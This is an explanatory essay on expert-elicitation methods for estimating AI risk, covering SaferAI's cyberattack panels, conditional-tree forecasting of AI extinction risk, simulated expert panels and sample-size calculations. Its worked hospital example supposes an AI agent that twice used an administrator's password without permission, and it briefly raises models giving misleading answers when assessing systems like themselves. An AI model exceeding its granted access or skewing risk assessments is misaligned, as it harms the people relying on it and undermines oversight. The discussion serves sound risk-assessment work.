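The nonprofit SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then saw five hacking exercises, from easy to hard. For each one, they estimated the group's chances if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve.

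The experts worked in two groups with the same materials, but the groups interpreted the exercises differently. One thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought the exercises were tidy puzzles and real malware development is messy, so solving them showed little. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

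Both frames are reasonable, and the organisers discovered the conflict only because they had more than one group. A single group might have settled on one frame and reported a narrow range of estimates. The comparison is very small, though. Only seven of the 20 experts invited answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misunderstood what was asked. Some participants also felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty pushed them to raise each estimate. Organisers could test this by reversing the order for half the experts.

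The discussion also showed that the question left out details. Experts asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or just once. They had been assuming different things about such details. A panel needs to know this before it treats a difference between two estimates as a disagreement about risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's larger study, covers nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts worked on one of them, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert estimated ten quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, at five levels of AI ability. The experts could question one another's reasoning, but the organisers had already chosen the quantities and, with help from four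 other specialists, the nine kinds of attack. A danger missed at that stage would have had little chance of entering the estimates.

### Asking what would change a forecaster's mind

A conditional tree starts with an expert's view of the long-term risk and works back to earlier signs. An interviewer asks the expert for an event that is reasonably likely to happen by, say, 2030 and would substantially change their estimate of the risk. The expert then assumes that the event has or hasn't happened and names a later event that would change the estimate again.

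For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One question was whether by 2030 AI systems will have done something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the extinction risk. An event scored highly only if it was fairly likely and would change that view substantially.

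The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones. One reason for the gap is that popular questions are often interesting in themselves, and nobody chose them as signs of extinction risk.

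The interviews also changed which topics came up. Harm caused by AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 7% in the popular ones. Making AI systems reliably follow human intentions made up 20% and 12%, respectively. Faster AI progress was the most common topic in both lists, but its share was smaller in the interviews. The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what was informative. Superforecasters put more weight on concrete harms, while experts put more on advanced capabilities and on whether AI had been successfully aligned.

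This is fairly direct evidence that a procedure can bring new considerations into a discussion, but the comparison was with public websites, not another kind of panel. All the experts were highly concerned about AI, so they may have been better at thinking of signs of danger than of safety. The researchers tested how informative the questions were, not whether using them improves forecasts of extinction or makes those forecasts less dependent on wording. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, because their version took so much work.

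### Simulated experts

Human experts are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead, as Barrett and colleagues did for the cyberattack safety case. In a simulated Delphi, researchers give each model a description of an expert, such as a malware specialist or a former intelligence analyst, and have it answer as that expert. Another model then summarises the answers, and each simulated expert revises its estimate.

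Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panels to predict it from other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading 2025 models, the predictions were off by about five percentage points on average. These panels can therefore make good use of evidence, at least when the question closely resembles the examples they have seen.

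Simulated experts seem less useful for finding different frames. Changing the expert's description while using the same model changed first-round estimates by an average of 2.4 percentage points. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the difference shrank to 0.5 points. Changing the model while keeping the description made a difference of 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after the exchange. Five experts simulated by the same model may therefore differ much more in vocabulary than in judgement. An organiser who wants variety should use several models.

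The choice of model can also determine which human frame a simulation resembles. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot, their GPT-5.1 panel came within five points of the group that took the exercises seriously, and their Claude Opus 4.1 panel gave even higher estimates. But SaferAI's own simulated experts, which used other Claude models, tended to agree with its more conservative human experts. Any one of these simulations, run alone, would have seemed to confirm one side of the dispute.

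SaferAI found that its simulated experts' estimates also varied less than those of real experts. Murray and colleagues point out that this could reflect a lack of diversity among the simulated experts. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes as much as 70% lower.

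AI models can also show framing effects. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives each a probability. They used the disease problem and an adapted version of it. In the original problem, Jev almost always picked the sure program, so its choices look much more consistent than people's. But describing the outcomes as deaths raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In the adapted version, describing the outcomes as losses lowered that probability by 11 points. The final choices alone would not have revealed either effect.

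Jev is a specialised model, and a language model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently. Still, the reversal is a reason to be wary of using models to predict how people will react to a wording. A model may also have learned the answer to a famous problem from its training data, so organisers should test it on new problems.

The best use of simulated experts may be to test a study before human experts take part. An organiser can give them two wordings hundreds of times and read their reasoning to see why the answers differ. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar after noticing that simulated estimates of ransom payments were too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two to get $165,000 per attack, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. A human expert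 could easily have made the same mistake. A clearer question brought the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate within 6% of the human median.

Replacing the panel with models is harder to defend. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some of the 22 experts doubted that simulated experts had been validated well enough. It also warns of circularity, because the models estimating AI risks are built in the same way as the systems they assess. A model that recognises it is assessing systems like itself might give misleading answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate simulated one.

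### A panel of 40 reviewing one risk case

Suppose a regulator asks 40 experts to review a risk case against an AI agent that manages hospital computer systems. In tests, the agent twice used an administrator's password without permission. The panel must estimate the chance that the agent will cause an outage lasting at least a day at ten or more hospitals within a year.

The organisers write two versions with the same facts. The "tool" version arranges them around the staff who set up and supervise the software, while the "agent" version arranges them around what the system did. Both mention the passwords and every safeguard. The organisers randomly assign 20 experts to each version. Each expert reads it alone and sends in an estimate, a plausible range and their reasons.

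Before any discussion, each expert also lists what the document leaves out, including at least one danger and one safeguard. Readers of the tool version might ask whether night staff know how to override the software, while readers of the agent version might ask whether the agent could copy the password for later use. The organisers combine the lists and keep even the items that only one person named, since a group discussion could easily miss them. They answer what they can, such as whether the hospitals could work on paper for a day, and send everyone the combined list with the answers.

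The experts then read the other version and meet in eight groups of five, so that every group includes people who started with each version. Mixed groups can reduce a framing effect, as they did in Yaniv's experiments, but a facilitator still has to ask the quieter members what they noticed. Members don't have to agree, and afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate. The organisers report the results by the version people read first. The figures below are invented.

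| Version read first | Average first estimate | Average second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 15% | 18% |
| Agent | 25% | 21% |
| Difference | 10 points | 3 points |

Only the first estimates isolate the effect of the framing, because by the second round everyone has read both versions and heard other people's arguments. The smaller difference in the second round might mean that discussion helped people weigh both sets of considerations, or just that they moved towards the middle. The organisers should therefore publish the reasons people gave for changing their minds, along with the combined list, marked to show which version each item came from.

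### How small an effect could this panel detect?

Even the first-round difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. The number of people needed in each half of a split-sample test is roughly

n = 16σ² / d²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates within each half and d is the difference the organisers want to detect. The 16 gives them about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a ten-point difference takes 16 × 625 / 100, or 100 people in each half.

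With only 20 people in each half, the panel could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. It would miss a real ten-point effect roughly three times out of four. If the observed difference were ten points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to 26, so the organisers could not rule out either zero effect or a very large one. They should report this interval, because "we found no significant framing effect" would sound far more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

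Five such panels, each testing the same two arrangements of the facts, would together have 100 people per version. The organisers could instead ask everyone a related question before handing out the versions, such as how often hospital software causes long outages. If the answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later estimates, adjusting for them would cut the number of people needed per version from 100 to about 51. The question might create an anchor, so it should not suggest any numbers.

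For very rare events, organisers should compare ratios instead of percentage points. A change from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 points, but it triples the estimated risk. If experts' estimates typically vary by a factor of ten (a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), detecting a threefold difference takes about 70 people in each half, which is still far more than most expert panels have.

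### Time, dropout and false balance

If each of the 40 experts spent three days on the hospital case, the review would take 120 working days of expert time, plus the time to write and check two versions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say that one risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to a guide that Lorenz and Fritz cite. A company deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait that long, but it could still ask a few people to give private estimates and point out missing considerations before they meet.

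Recruitment may be harder than the review itself. In Hemming and colleagues' study, 24% of participants withdrew after the first round. At that rate, an organiser would need to start with 53 experts to finish with 40. SaferAI approached 43 specialists to get nine for its larger study. With the same response rate, the organiser would have to approach about 250 people to get 53. There may not be that many people who understand both AI agents and hospital systems.

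Dropout can also distort the framing test. If the agent version annoys sceptical experts and they leave, the average estimate in that half will rise even if the wording changed nobody's mind. The organisers should include every first-round estimate in the test and report how many people left each half. They may still exclude the dropouts from the panel's final estimate, because the dropouts never saw the corrections or heard the discussion.

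Using two frames can create a false balance. Giving the tool and agent versions equal space may suggest that they are equally accurate, or that the truth lies halfway between the estimates from the two halves of the panel. But if the investigation shows that a technician had told the agent to use the administrator's password, there is one less reason to be alarmed by the agent version. The panel should then give that concern less weight, even if it was prominent in one version. Similarly, asking each expert for one danger and one safeguard helps fill the list, but the panel shouldn't assume that the two columns cancel out, because one untested backup system could matter more than ten safeguards that have nothing to do with an outage.
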